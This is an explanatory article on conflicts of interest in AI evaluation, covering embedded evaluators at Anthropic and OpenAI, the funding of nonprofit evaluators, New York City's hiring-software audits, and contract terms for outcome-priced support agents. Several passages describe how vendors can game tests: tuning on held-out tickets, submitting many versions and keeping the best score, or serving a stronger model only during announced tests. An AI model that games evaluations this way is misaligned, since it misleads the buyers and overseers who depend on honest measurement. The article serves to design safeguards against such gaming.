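The letter also asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but it doesn't say who should provide the funding. Several signatories run evaluation organizations, and the condition about other business would exclude many large consulting firms that could compete with them. The condition is still sensible, and Congress placed similar restrictions on financial auditors after Enron.

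### Anthropic pays a business partner

Anthropic announced an embedded evaluator on the day the Forum published its letter, but the arrangement does not appear to meet the letter's terms. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consulting firm Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, led by Faculty, its specialist AI business. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) combines the two investments in its headline, but neither is a fee, and the announcement gives no price for the assessments.

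Losing the evaluation work would have little effect on Accenture's finances. Anthropic's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year. Even if all of it went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of the firm's revenue, which was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. A small nonprofit would depend far more on such a client.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic creates a bigger conflict of interest. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture built around its AI model, Claude, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. By September 2026, Accenture was the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Suppose Accenture earns $300 million a year from helping clients adopt Claude, and a report of a serious flaw in Claude would lead them to postpone a tenth of that work. Publishing the report would cost Accenture $30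 million, even if Anthropic welcomed the criticism.

However, Accenture also helps clients use other developers' models, so it could move some of its Claude work to those models. It has a reason to look for faults too, because it would suffer if Claude damaged Accenture's systems or a client's. That reason is stronger for faults its clients would notice than for rare disasters or dangers to people who aren't clients.

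Anthropic was open about the conflict of interest in paying its own evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company is paying directly because pooled and government funding, which it says would be better, do not exist yet. Anthropic also said that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. It argued for starting anyway because evaluators inside the company can watch a model take shape during training, talk to employees and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. It chose Accenture as the evaluator partly because the firm knows how businesses use AI.

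This is a good argument for not waiting. If a pooled fund takes three years to set up, an evaluator with a conflict of interest may be better than none, as long as readers know about it. But it is a weaker argument for choosing a major business partner, since Anthropic could have paid an organization that sells nothing else to it or its customers. The practical difficulty is staffing, because METR's pilot at Anthropic involved one person and a permanent program would need many more, whom a consulting firm can recruit quickly.

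### OpenAI's assessor and a rival's investment

OpenAI announced the first phase of its own embedded assessments in November 2026. One of its assessors, Goodfire, studies what happens inside AI models as they produce answers. Bak-Coleman noticed that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025.

If Anthropic still owns those shares, Goodfire could have an unusual conflict of interest, because one of its owners might gain when OpenAI looks bad. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, but it bans financial control only by the company under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking that rule. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

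Goodfire may also want OpenAI to hire it again, which would push it toward leniency. The two incentives do not cancel out, because readers could suspect the competitor's influence behind a harsh finding or the client's behind a mild one. The best protection is evidence that someone else can check, or a second assessor with no link to either company. The Forum's letter recommends using several evaluation organizations and publishing their disagreements.

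### Where the nonprofits get their money

An evaluator that refuses fees still needs funding. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, is unusually specific about its funding in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as personal, unrestricted donations. The companies themselves gave it nothing, and as of November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

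Unrestricted donations are much safer than fees. No donor can demand a particular result, and Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. Some donors who work at AI companies may even want stricter scrutiny of their employer. But these employees often hold much of their wealth in company shares. Suppose an evaluator with a $10 million budget gets 32% of it from one developer's employees, who give in proportion to the value of their shares. If a damaging report halved the share price, the evaluator would lose $1.6 million even if no donor objected to its work.

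The 38% may also understate these ties. Transluce counts someone as a "developer employee" only if they worked for the developer when they donated. This excludes a person who left Anthropic last year and donated shares this year, as well as an outside investor in the company. Transluce could ask about donors' shareholdings instead of their current employer, although small donors might reasonably object to reporting them.

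Transluce owns no shares in AI developers. At a minimum, it bars people from evaluating a developer if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent. It promises that if it ever charges for an evaluation, it will disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same.

METR has been stricter about fees. As of 2025, it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to models and computing credits. If a test consists of 10,000 long tasks that cost $20 each to run, free computing saves the evaluator $200,000. METR also asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a staff member's conflicts would trust the assessment materially less. This is a good question, but METR's own staff have to guess how the outsider would answer it.

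In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) thinks many outsiders would have less trust. The post maps links between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the Forum's members. Some investors in AI companies also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their donations and worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies.

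The comparison is fair as a point about public trust, and the ICML study also found concentrated funding. But the map can't show in which direction funding might bias results. A donor who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might welcome alarming results, even if they hurt an investment. Shared funders could also influence which risks evaluators test. Evaluators could report honestly on whether models help build weapons and still do little work on whether models treat job applicants fairly.

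### Former employers and job offers

Bak-Coleman makes more specific complaints about AEF-1 in a second post. The checklist asks whether evaluators "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, so it misses someone who left last month, finished a consulting contract or is waiting for a job offer. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

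The post gives three examples. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026 before the company's planned stock market listing, was discussing a job at Anthropic. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI.

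Bak-Coleman found these connections in public documents. The post links to METR's own report for the job talks, so METR had disclosed them to readers even though the checklist item was marked "No". The post says the report's checklist did not mention the former OpenAI employee's recent job. Readers could find that connection only by looking up the people involved. None of the examples shows that anyone changed a finding.

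AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, and a job offer would surely count. The disagreement is about whether a general rule is enough. Such a rule lets evaluators decide which of their own ties are relevant, and people tend to trust their own impartiality. Asking directly about the past four years removes that decision.

Disclosing a recent job is easy, but banning everyone who has had one would exclude many of the people who understand how a frontier company monitors its agents, because they learned it by working at one. Bak-Coleman points to a compromise in medicine. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write guidelines, they let experts with a relevant tie join the debate but not vote on any recommendation the tie concerns. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain the company's systems to the evaluation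 team without helping to decide whether they were adequate.

Job offers are easier to deal with because they lie in the future. Suppose an evaluator earning $200,000 a year hopes for an $800,000 job at the developer, and believes a harsh report would cut the chance of getting it from 30% to 20%. The report would then cost the evaluator an expected $60,000 in the first year alone. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to protect developers' secrets. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year after assessing it would also weaken this incentive, though it would make evaluators harder to recruit.

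### Access as payment

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't prevent the prospect of future access from influencing present evaluations. A developer that dislikes a report can invite a different evaluator next time or answer questions more slowly. An organization whose reputation depends on access to these companies therefore has a lot to lose even if it is unpaid.

METR's recent work provides some evidence against the worst version of this worry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In a later report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the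 grounds that it could help other developers. An evaluator concerned only with being invited back might have omitted that disclosure.

Readers of the later report still had to take much of METR's judgment on trust. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and say whether redactions affect the conclusions, as SecureBio does. They also want companies to explain any refusal to provide information, and evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A fixed schedule helps because a missing report is a warning, whereas nobody notices if a one-off assessment goes unpublished.

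These promises remain weak as long as the developer can end the arrangement. In other industries with onsite inspection, the law often gives inspectors the right to be there, so a nuclear plant, for example, can't dismiss an inspector over a bad report.

### Who could pay instead

The common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would work much like the central pool in the Gujarat experiment. If five developers each put in $40 million a year, an evaluator that criticized one of them would still be paid. But if contributions were voluntary, that developer could leave and take 20% of the budget with it. A compulsory levy would prevent this, which is one reason the fund would probably need government involvement.

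Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, where hundreds of factories needed audits. With five developers and perhaps six capable evaluators, the evaluators would keep getting the same few clients. Some would have to decline because of past work or competitors' investments, and in some years the fund might have only one evaluator to choose from. Taking the choice away from the developer would still help.

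American banks already pay for their supervisors through compulsory fees. This works less well when a bank can choose its supervisor. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to supervision by the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that depended on fees from the institutions it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis. A levy on AI developers could fail in the same way if several bodies competed to collect it.

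In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023), the latter a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments set the required outcomes, license private regulators to achieve them, and make AI companies buy the services of one. Competition should encourage these regulators to develop better methods, which governments may be too slow to do. The main risk is that competition also lets developers look for the easiest regulator, so the system depends on the government noticing lenient regulators and withdrawing their licenses.

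Developers would have more to gain from certification if it brought legal benefits. An early version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A developer that expected this protection to save it $100 million would have a strong reason to look for a certifier likely to approve it, even if every certifier charged the same flat fee.

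Governments can also do the testing themselves, as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't lose a client when they report a harsh finding. But they have often depended on developers to grant access voluntarily, and a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed has its own conflict of interest.

Other reformers have focused on audit quality. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI assurance levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. They find that current assessments mostly test what models can do, and that the few developers who take part do so voluntarily. They want every frontier developer to be audited as a whole organization,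 including its security and management.

The levels would stop a company from using the same word for a week of remote testing and a year of inspections. They would also make prices easier to compare, because clients would have to specify what they were buying. They would not remove the auditor's financial interest. An auditor with full access and a large consulting contract can see more than an auditor with neither, but it also has more reason to soften its findings, so readers would need to know both the level of the audit and who paid for it.

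### What the EU and Illinois require

The European Union has started to define independence in more detail. Developers who sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their riskiest models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop on a system for scoring evaluators. The document, written at the EU's AI Office, says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Experts from 19 organizations attended the workshop, and some suggested changes to the criteria for financial independence.

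A score is more flexible than a ban, since an evaluator with a small tie could still qualify. But it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another unless there is a minimum for each. Suppose expertise and independence are worth 50 points each, and an evaluator needs 70 in total to qualify. A team with all 50 points for expertise would pass with only 20 for independence.

Setting the minimum too high could also leave the EU with fewer external evaluations. The code lets a developer go ahead without external evaluators if it has made a proper effort to find suitable ones and failed. If a strict rule disqualified everyone who had recently worked for a developer or taken its money, more developers might be able to use that exception.

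Illinois took a simpler approach with SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues quote. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and "retain a third party" every year to audit their compliance with the law's requirements. The developer still hires the auditor. It also writes the plan, so an honest auditor can find that the developer met all its commitments even if it committed to little.

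### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires some AI audits in which the client chooses and pays the auditor. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has covered employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have audited the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

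The auditor mainly calculates *impact ratios*, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. Suppose the furniture retailer's software selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs. The impact ratio for women is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no passing score. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software, though the figure might help someone who sues.

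The city's rules define independence more clearly than many AI laws. They exclude anyone who was ever involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. They also exclude auditors who work for the employer or the software vendor during the audit, or who have a significant financial interest in either. The rules allow a fee for the audit, and they do not clearly prohibit a job offer from either party if the job starts the month after the audit. Bak-Coleman found a similar gap in AEF-1.

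The data can also hide a problem without any dishonesty. The auditor is allowed to combine figures from several employers that use the same tool, provided that an employer relying on the audit has contributed its own data or never used the tool before. Suppose the other employers had 4,900 male and 4,900 female applicants, and the tool selected 40% of the men and 38% of the women. Adding the retailer's 200 applicants gives a combined ratio of about 0.95, which is correct for the whole group but hides the retailer's ratio of 0.75.

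For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required information from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law.

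Some employers reportedly paid for an audit and then, on their lawyers' advice, did not publish it. If the unpublished audits mostly had bad results, the published ones make hiring software look fairer than it is, even if every auditor did honest work. A public register of all commissioned audits would reveal which ones were not published, much as disclosing every proposed credit rating would reveal the ratings that were never published.

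Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. In practice, auditors and their clients decided between themselves much of what the law meant.

The city enforced the law mostly in response to complaints, and it received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. These findings suggest that many employers could ignore the rules with little risk of enforcement.

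None of these studies recalculated the published impact ratios from the original data, so they can't show whether paid auditors biased their results. They do show that an auditor's independence matters little if the client can decide that no audit is necessary. Frontier developers are few and closely watched, so a missing audit would be more obvious. It would be harder to notice that an audit had left out a model the developer used only internally.

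## Contracts that separate the payment from the measurement

Under New York City's hiring law, the client could decide that no audit was necessary. A private buyer can avoid this by writing the measurement into the contract before the work starts. The furniture retailer can still pay its optimization vendor $10,000 per point, as long as someone else measures the improvement.

### Agreeing the baseline, metric and exclusions first

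The simplest protection is to define the measurement in a page attached to the contract. The page might set the baseline as the average of the past 12 months, count a conversation as settled only if the customer doesn't contact the retailer again by any channel within seven days, and exclude fraud reports. The vendor then can't use an unusually bad month as the baseline, choose its metric after seeing the results, or drop the conversations its agent got wrong. The exclusions should depend only on what the retailer knows before the agent answers, such as the topic the customer selected.

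Writing the page takes a few days of negotiation and reduces flexibility. For example, if the retailer simplifies its returns policy in June, the old baseline no longer applies. The contract can list events that allow the page to be revised, as long as both sides must sign the new version.

A vendor can still get around this by negotiating easy terms. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe how US government agencies, which must set their own performance goals, learned to pick goals they could reliably meet. The Department of Homeland Security reported that its system for flagging suspicious travelers and cargo exceeded its target on every measure, but none of those measures covered accuracy or false alarms. The retailer should therefore propose the metric rather than leave it to the vendor.

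### Keeping the test away from the vendor

The retailer or a third party should keep the held-out tickets and the correct answers so that the vendor can't tune on them. *The Artificial Intelligence Benchmark*, a guide from the law firm Shumaker, recommends requiring the AI to meet agreed thresholds on the buyer's own systems and data, because vendors usually demonstrate their products on a narrow set of cases.

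The contract must also limit how many times the vendor can be tested. Even a vendor that never sees a ticket can submit many versions and keep the highest score, which is partly luck, as in the earlier example of 20 versions. With 1,000 tickets and the same 70% success rate, the best of 20 independent scores would be about 2.7 points too high on average, and the best of three about 1.2.

Most AI agents run on the vendor's own servers, so the vendor receives each test ticket when the retailer runs it. The same tickets are then no longer a held-out test for the next version. The retailer can use recent tickets for each new version, but someone has to work out the correct answers. At five minutes per ticket, 1,000 tickets take about 83 hours.

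The tests should also be unannounced, like the back-checks in Gujarat, or the vendor could answer them with a more expensive model than customers will get. In June 2026, the General Services Administration proposed a contract clause for language models that process US government data, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The clause would let the government run automated tests at any time without disclosing them to the contractor beforehand, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains. The tests would check for biased answers, but a buyer could use the same approach to measure accuracy. The clause was still a proposal in August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, submitted its *Comments on Proposed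 GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

### Holding back a random share of customers

Colorado's labor department tested an AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in benefit claims. According to Ho and colleagues, reviewers liked the tool, and results were better than historical baselines. But in a randomized trial, the tool didn't save time compared with a control group. A vendor paid for beating the historical baseline might have collected a fee anyway.

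The retailer can run a similar trial by sending randomly chosen customers to the old agent. This randomized holdout guards against a bad baseline month, a change in policy or a quiet season, because all of these affect both groups. Assigning customers is better than assigning individual conversations, because someone who comes back then gets the same agent.

The number of conversations needed depends mainly on the size of the gain. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

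*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size (80% power). To tell 73% from 70%, the retailer needs 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.197) / 0.0009, or about 3,550 conversations in each group. A gain half as large would need about four times as many.

| True gain, from 70% | Conversations in each group | Time needed at 10,000 a month | At 500 a month | At 40 a month |
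|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3,550 | 3 weeks | 14 months | 15 years |
| 6 points | 855 | 5 days | 3½ months | 3½ years |
| 12 points | 195 | 1 day | 3½ weeks | 10 months |

Even with 3,550 conversations per group, the measured gain has a margin of error of about 2.1 points, or $21,000 on the retailer's bill, either way.

The holdout is fairly cheap. If the old agent is 3 points worse, sending it 3,550 conversations leaves about 107 more for employees to handle. At $8 each, these cost less than $900, although the retailer also has to keep the old agent running. The retailer could send only 10% of customers to the old agent, but it would then need a total of about 20,200 conversations instead of 7,100.

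A vendor that controls which customers go to each agent could send those with harder questions to the old one, and a vendor that hosts the old agent could let it deteriorate. The retailer should assign the customers itself and keep a fixed copy of the old agent. The design can also be unfair to the vendor. If the vendor rewrites the retailer's help pages and both agents use them, the old agent improves too, and the measured gain is too small.

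### What small buyers can do

A company with 500 conversations a month can't verify a 3-point gain within a year, and one with 40 a month, about as many as bosbeest's firm has, realistically never can. For simple tasks such as sorting tickets, a company can run the old and new versions on the same tickets. If the two versions disagree on 10% of tickets, about 860 tickets are enough to detect a 3-point gain. This doesn't work as well for conversations, because what customers write next depends on the agent's last answer.

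Small buyers could also pool their data, perhaps through a trade association. This would show how well the agent works on average, though it might still work badly for a particular buyer. Otherwise, a small buyer is probably better off paying a modest flat price with a short notice period than paying for a gain it can't measure.

### Rereading a random sample

A simple equivalent of the Gujarat back-checks in a support contract is to have someone reread a random sample of the conversations the vendor billed for. This discourages the vendor from counting generously or tuning to a lenient judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, also recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

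The contract has to specify what happens when the reader finds errors. Suppose the vendor bills 10,000 conversations at $0.99 each and 1,500 of them were not solved. The retailer rereads 200 of the 10,000 and finds about 30 errors. If the vendor refunds only those 30, it loses about $30 and has almost no reason to count more carefully. If the contract applies the 15% error rate to the whole bill, the vendor loses $1,485.

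At three minutes per conversation, the check takes ten hours. The error rate estimated from the sample could easily be 5 points too high or too low, so the two sides might agree to ignore small discrepancies. The vendor can also dispute the reader's judgments, sometimes rightly, since the retailer saves money when the reader is strict. A third person who doesn't know either side's verdict could decide those cases.

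The check also has to happen quickly. Under Sierra's *Platform Services Agreement* (2026), the customer normally has 30 days from the invoice date to dispute a charge, and payments are non-refundable unless the contract says otherwise. A retailer that wants to check conversations three months later should negotiate that right before signing.

### Capping the fee and holding some of it back

A fee cap limits how much the buyer overpays when every other check fails. If the retailer caps the fee at $80,000, it pays that amount for a false 12-point gain instead of $120,000. A cap also makes the bill more predictable. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's O'Reilly calls the loss of predictability and control the biggest challenge of outcome-based pricing. But under the cap, the vendor earns nothing extra for real gains above 8 points,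 and it can still inflate smaller gains.

The retailer can also make part of the fee depend on a second measurement six months later. Suppose the first measurement shows 12 points and the second shows 6, so the retailer should pay $60,000 in total. If it paid 70% of the $120,000 at the start, it has to recover $24,000 from the vendor. If it paid half, it can keep the rest. Withholding money is much easier than reclaiming it, especially from a startup that may have spent it.

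The vendor will probably charge more for waiting. It may also argue that the gain faded because the retailer changed its products, which is sometimes true. Unlike a second count by the vendor, a second randomized comparison would help settle that argument.

### Making it unprofitable to sell a useless service

A vendor can pass a fair test by luck. Suppose the retailer offers a $100,000 prize for passing a test that a useless service passes one time in twenty. A vendor that knows its service is useless still has a 5% chance of winning, which is worth $5,000 on average, so entering is profitable on average if it costs less than that. If the vendor can take 20 independent tests, its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and its chance at the prize is worth about $64,000.

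Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, derive a general condition for preventing this:

expected payment when there is no true gain ≤ cost of entry

They prove that when a buyer doesn't know how many vendors are useless, the contracts that protect it best in the worst case are exactly those that meet this condition. The size of the reward therefore matters as much as the strictness of the test. In one example, a drug trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that tests a drug it knows is ineffective loses $5 million on average. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average.

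A drug company can't avoid the cost of the trial, but an AI vendor may be able to produce another version for a few dollars. The retailer would therefore have to charge an entry fee for every test, here $5,000. A useless vendor that tried up to 20 times, stopping if it passed, would pay about $64,000 in fees on average, which cancels its expected winnings. A promise to assign ten engineers to the project wouldn't replace the fee, because a vendor with nothing to offer could skip the work.

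Sierra's standard agreement has customers pay for a proof of concept and credits the money to them if they go on to buy the full service. This helps Sierra avoid customers who aren't serious, but it doesn't deter a vendor with a weak product.

A stricter test lets the retailer charge a lower entry fee. The two-sided test in the table wrongly shows an improvement for a useless service only one time in 40, so the fee could be $2,500. Bates and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration typically expects two successful trials. If the retailer required two separate passes, a useless service would pass both only one time in 1,600, and the fee could be as little as $63. But a good service with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass both only 64% of the time.

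The prize can vary with the result. Statisticians call the payment divided by the entry fee an *e-value* if it is never negative and averages no more than 1 when there is no true gain. Suppose a useless service has an 8% chance of a good result and a 2% chance of an excellent one. The retailer could pay $25,000 for a good result and $150,000 for an excellent one. The expected payment for a useless service is $2,000 plus $3,000, so a $5,000 entry fee still leaves the vendor with no expected profit.

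Without an entry fee, the retailer's contract fails this condition because it pays the vendor for gains but charges nothing for losses. If the true gain is zero and each group has 3,550 conversations, the vendor still earns about $4,300 on average through luck. With 200 conversations in each group, the average rises to about $18,300, so a smaller test needs a larger entry fee.

Bates and colleagues point out that these contracts will still keep out useless vendors that dislike risk, but may also keep out some good ones. A startup might not want to risk $18,300 on a noisy test even if its service works. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, a 2025 paper, proposes offering vendors a menu of contracts with different thresholds, prizes and entry costs. Each vendor chooses a contract based on what it privately knows.

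Asking vendors to predict their gain can encourage them to exaggerate it. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, shows that under one natural payment formula, any vendor with a real gain earns more on average by doing so. He constructs other formulas under which a vendor earns the most by predicting truthfully. These assume that the vendor makes its prediction before a verifiable experiment. He considers manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle", so the retailer still needs to control the test.

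### Contracts that restrict testing

Some vendors' contracts limit what a buyer may test or publish. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that almost signed a license forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. Last-minute negotiations removed the restriction. It may have been standard wording that the vendor didn't care much about. If so, other buyers could get similar clauses removed by asking.

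Freshworks' *Terms and Conditions* (2026) bar customers from using its technology for "competitive intelligence or performance benchmarking purposes". Read literally, this could cover a private held-out test. Sierra's standard agreement doesn't expressly ban benchmarking, but it allows automated access only through the features Sierra provides for it. A retailer that wants to use a program to send 1,000 test questions should get written permission first.

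Other contracts restrict publication. As of January 2026, Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* forbade customers from publishing benchmarks or performance information. Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) have a similar rule and also ban using the service for competitive analysis. But Intercom's *Additional Product Terms* tell customers not to rely on the AI's answers without independently evaluating their accuracy, so the company evidently expects them to check some answers privately.

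A ban on publishing test results mostly hurts small buyers, who can't run a useful test and need to learn from other people's. A large buyer can still check its own bill. The ban can also make the published evidence one-sided. Intercom advertises that Fin wins "every head-to-head test" on resolution rate, citing tests by its customers. Under Intercom's standard terms, a customer would need permission to publish the result of a test that Fin lost.

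Vendors have some reason to worry about unfair tests, since a competitor could set up their product badly and publish the comparison. A contract could address this by requiring anyone who publishes a test to include the method and give the vendor time to reply. Ho and colleagues advise buyers to refuse bans on testing and insist on the right to outside evaluation. Guidance for US federal agencies already calls for AI contracts to allow ongoing monitoring and independent evaluation.

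### Proving that the criteria came first

If the retailer and its vendor sign and date the test plan, they can prove to each other when they agreed on it. But outsiders who see only the final report can't tell whether the company chose its 85% pass mark before or after it scored 86%.

PRML, a tool whose developer was seeking money on the funding site Manifund in 2026, lets an evaluator show that it set its criteria before a test. The evaluator first writes the metric, threshold, dataset and other details in a file. The software computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and an independent service records the time. Anyone who later receives the file can check it against the hash. The developer says this proves only that the criteria came first, not that the result is correct. An evaluator could also register 20 different plans and reveal only the one that succeeded.

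Hardly anyone publishes criteria in advance. PRML's developer read 29 case studies from a Singapore testing program that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the rule for passing in only three. In another project, Evaluation Cards, the preregistration field was empty for essentially all of 635 benchmarks. PRML's developer has an interest in showing that the problem is common, but also reports a good objection from an assurance firm, which said its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. For a contract between two companies, a signed page stating the criteria is probably enough.

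### One agent under three contracts

Suppose the retailer's old agent and the vendor's new agent each settle 50 of every 100 conversations, so the true gain is zero, but the vendor counts 62 for the new agent. Under each of the following contracts, the vendor would receive $120,000 for a real 12-point gain.

With outcome-based pricing, the retailer pays $10,000 for each point the vendor reports. With a self-graded guarantee, it pays $120,000 up front, and the vendor refunds everything if its own count is below 60. With a third-party audit, the retailer pays a tester a flat $15,000 to run a randomized comparison. The vendor pays a $6,000 entry fee and receives $120,000 if it passes a test that a useless service passes 5% of the time.

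| Arrangement | No true gain, accurate vendor count | No true gain, vendor reports 12 points | True gain of 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based pricing | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Self-graded guarantee | $0 after the refund | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Third-party audit | $15,000 on average | $15,000 on average | $129,000 |

The figures in the first two rows leave out luck in the vendor's count. Those in the last column are for a test large enough to detect a 12-point gain almost every time. When the gain is zero, the audit contract usually costs the retailer $9,000, which is the tester's fee minus the entry fee. The useless service passes one time in twenty, and the retailer then pays $129,000.

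The audit costs $9,000 more than the other contracts when the gain is real, but saves $105,000 on average when the gain is zero and the vendor reports 12 points. If those are the only two possibilities, the audit is worth buying when the chance of a false gain is above about 8%. If the contract were a tenth of the size and the tester still charged $15,000, the fee would be more than the retailer could lose.

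Most outcome-based contracts charge for each resolution instead of each point gained, so the retailer would pay even if the new agent were no better than the old one and the vendor counted perfectly. With 10,000 conversations a month, an agent that resolves half of them would cost $59,400 a year at Intercom's price of $0.99 per resolution. Sacra's *Decagon per-resolution outcome pricing* gives a price of roughly $1.50 for Sierra, which would bring the annual cost to about $90,000. If the old agent resolved just as many, the new one is worth buying only if it costs less to run or does something else better.
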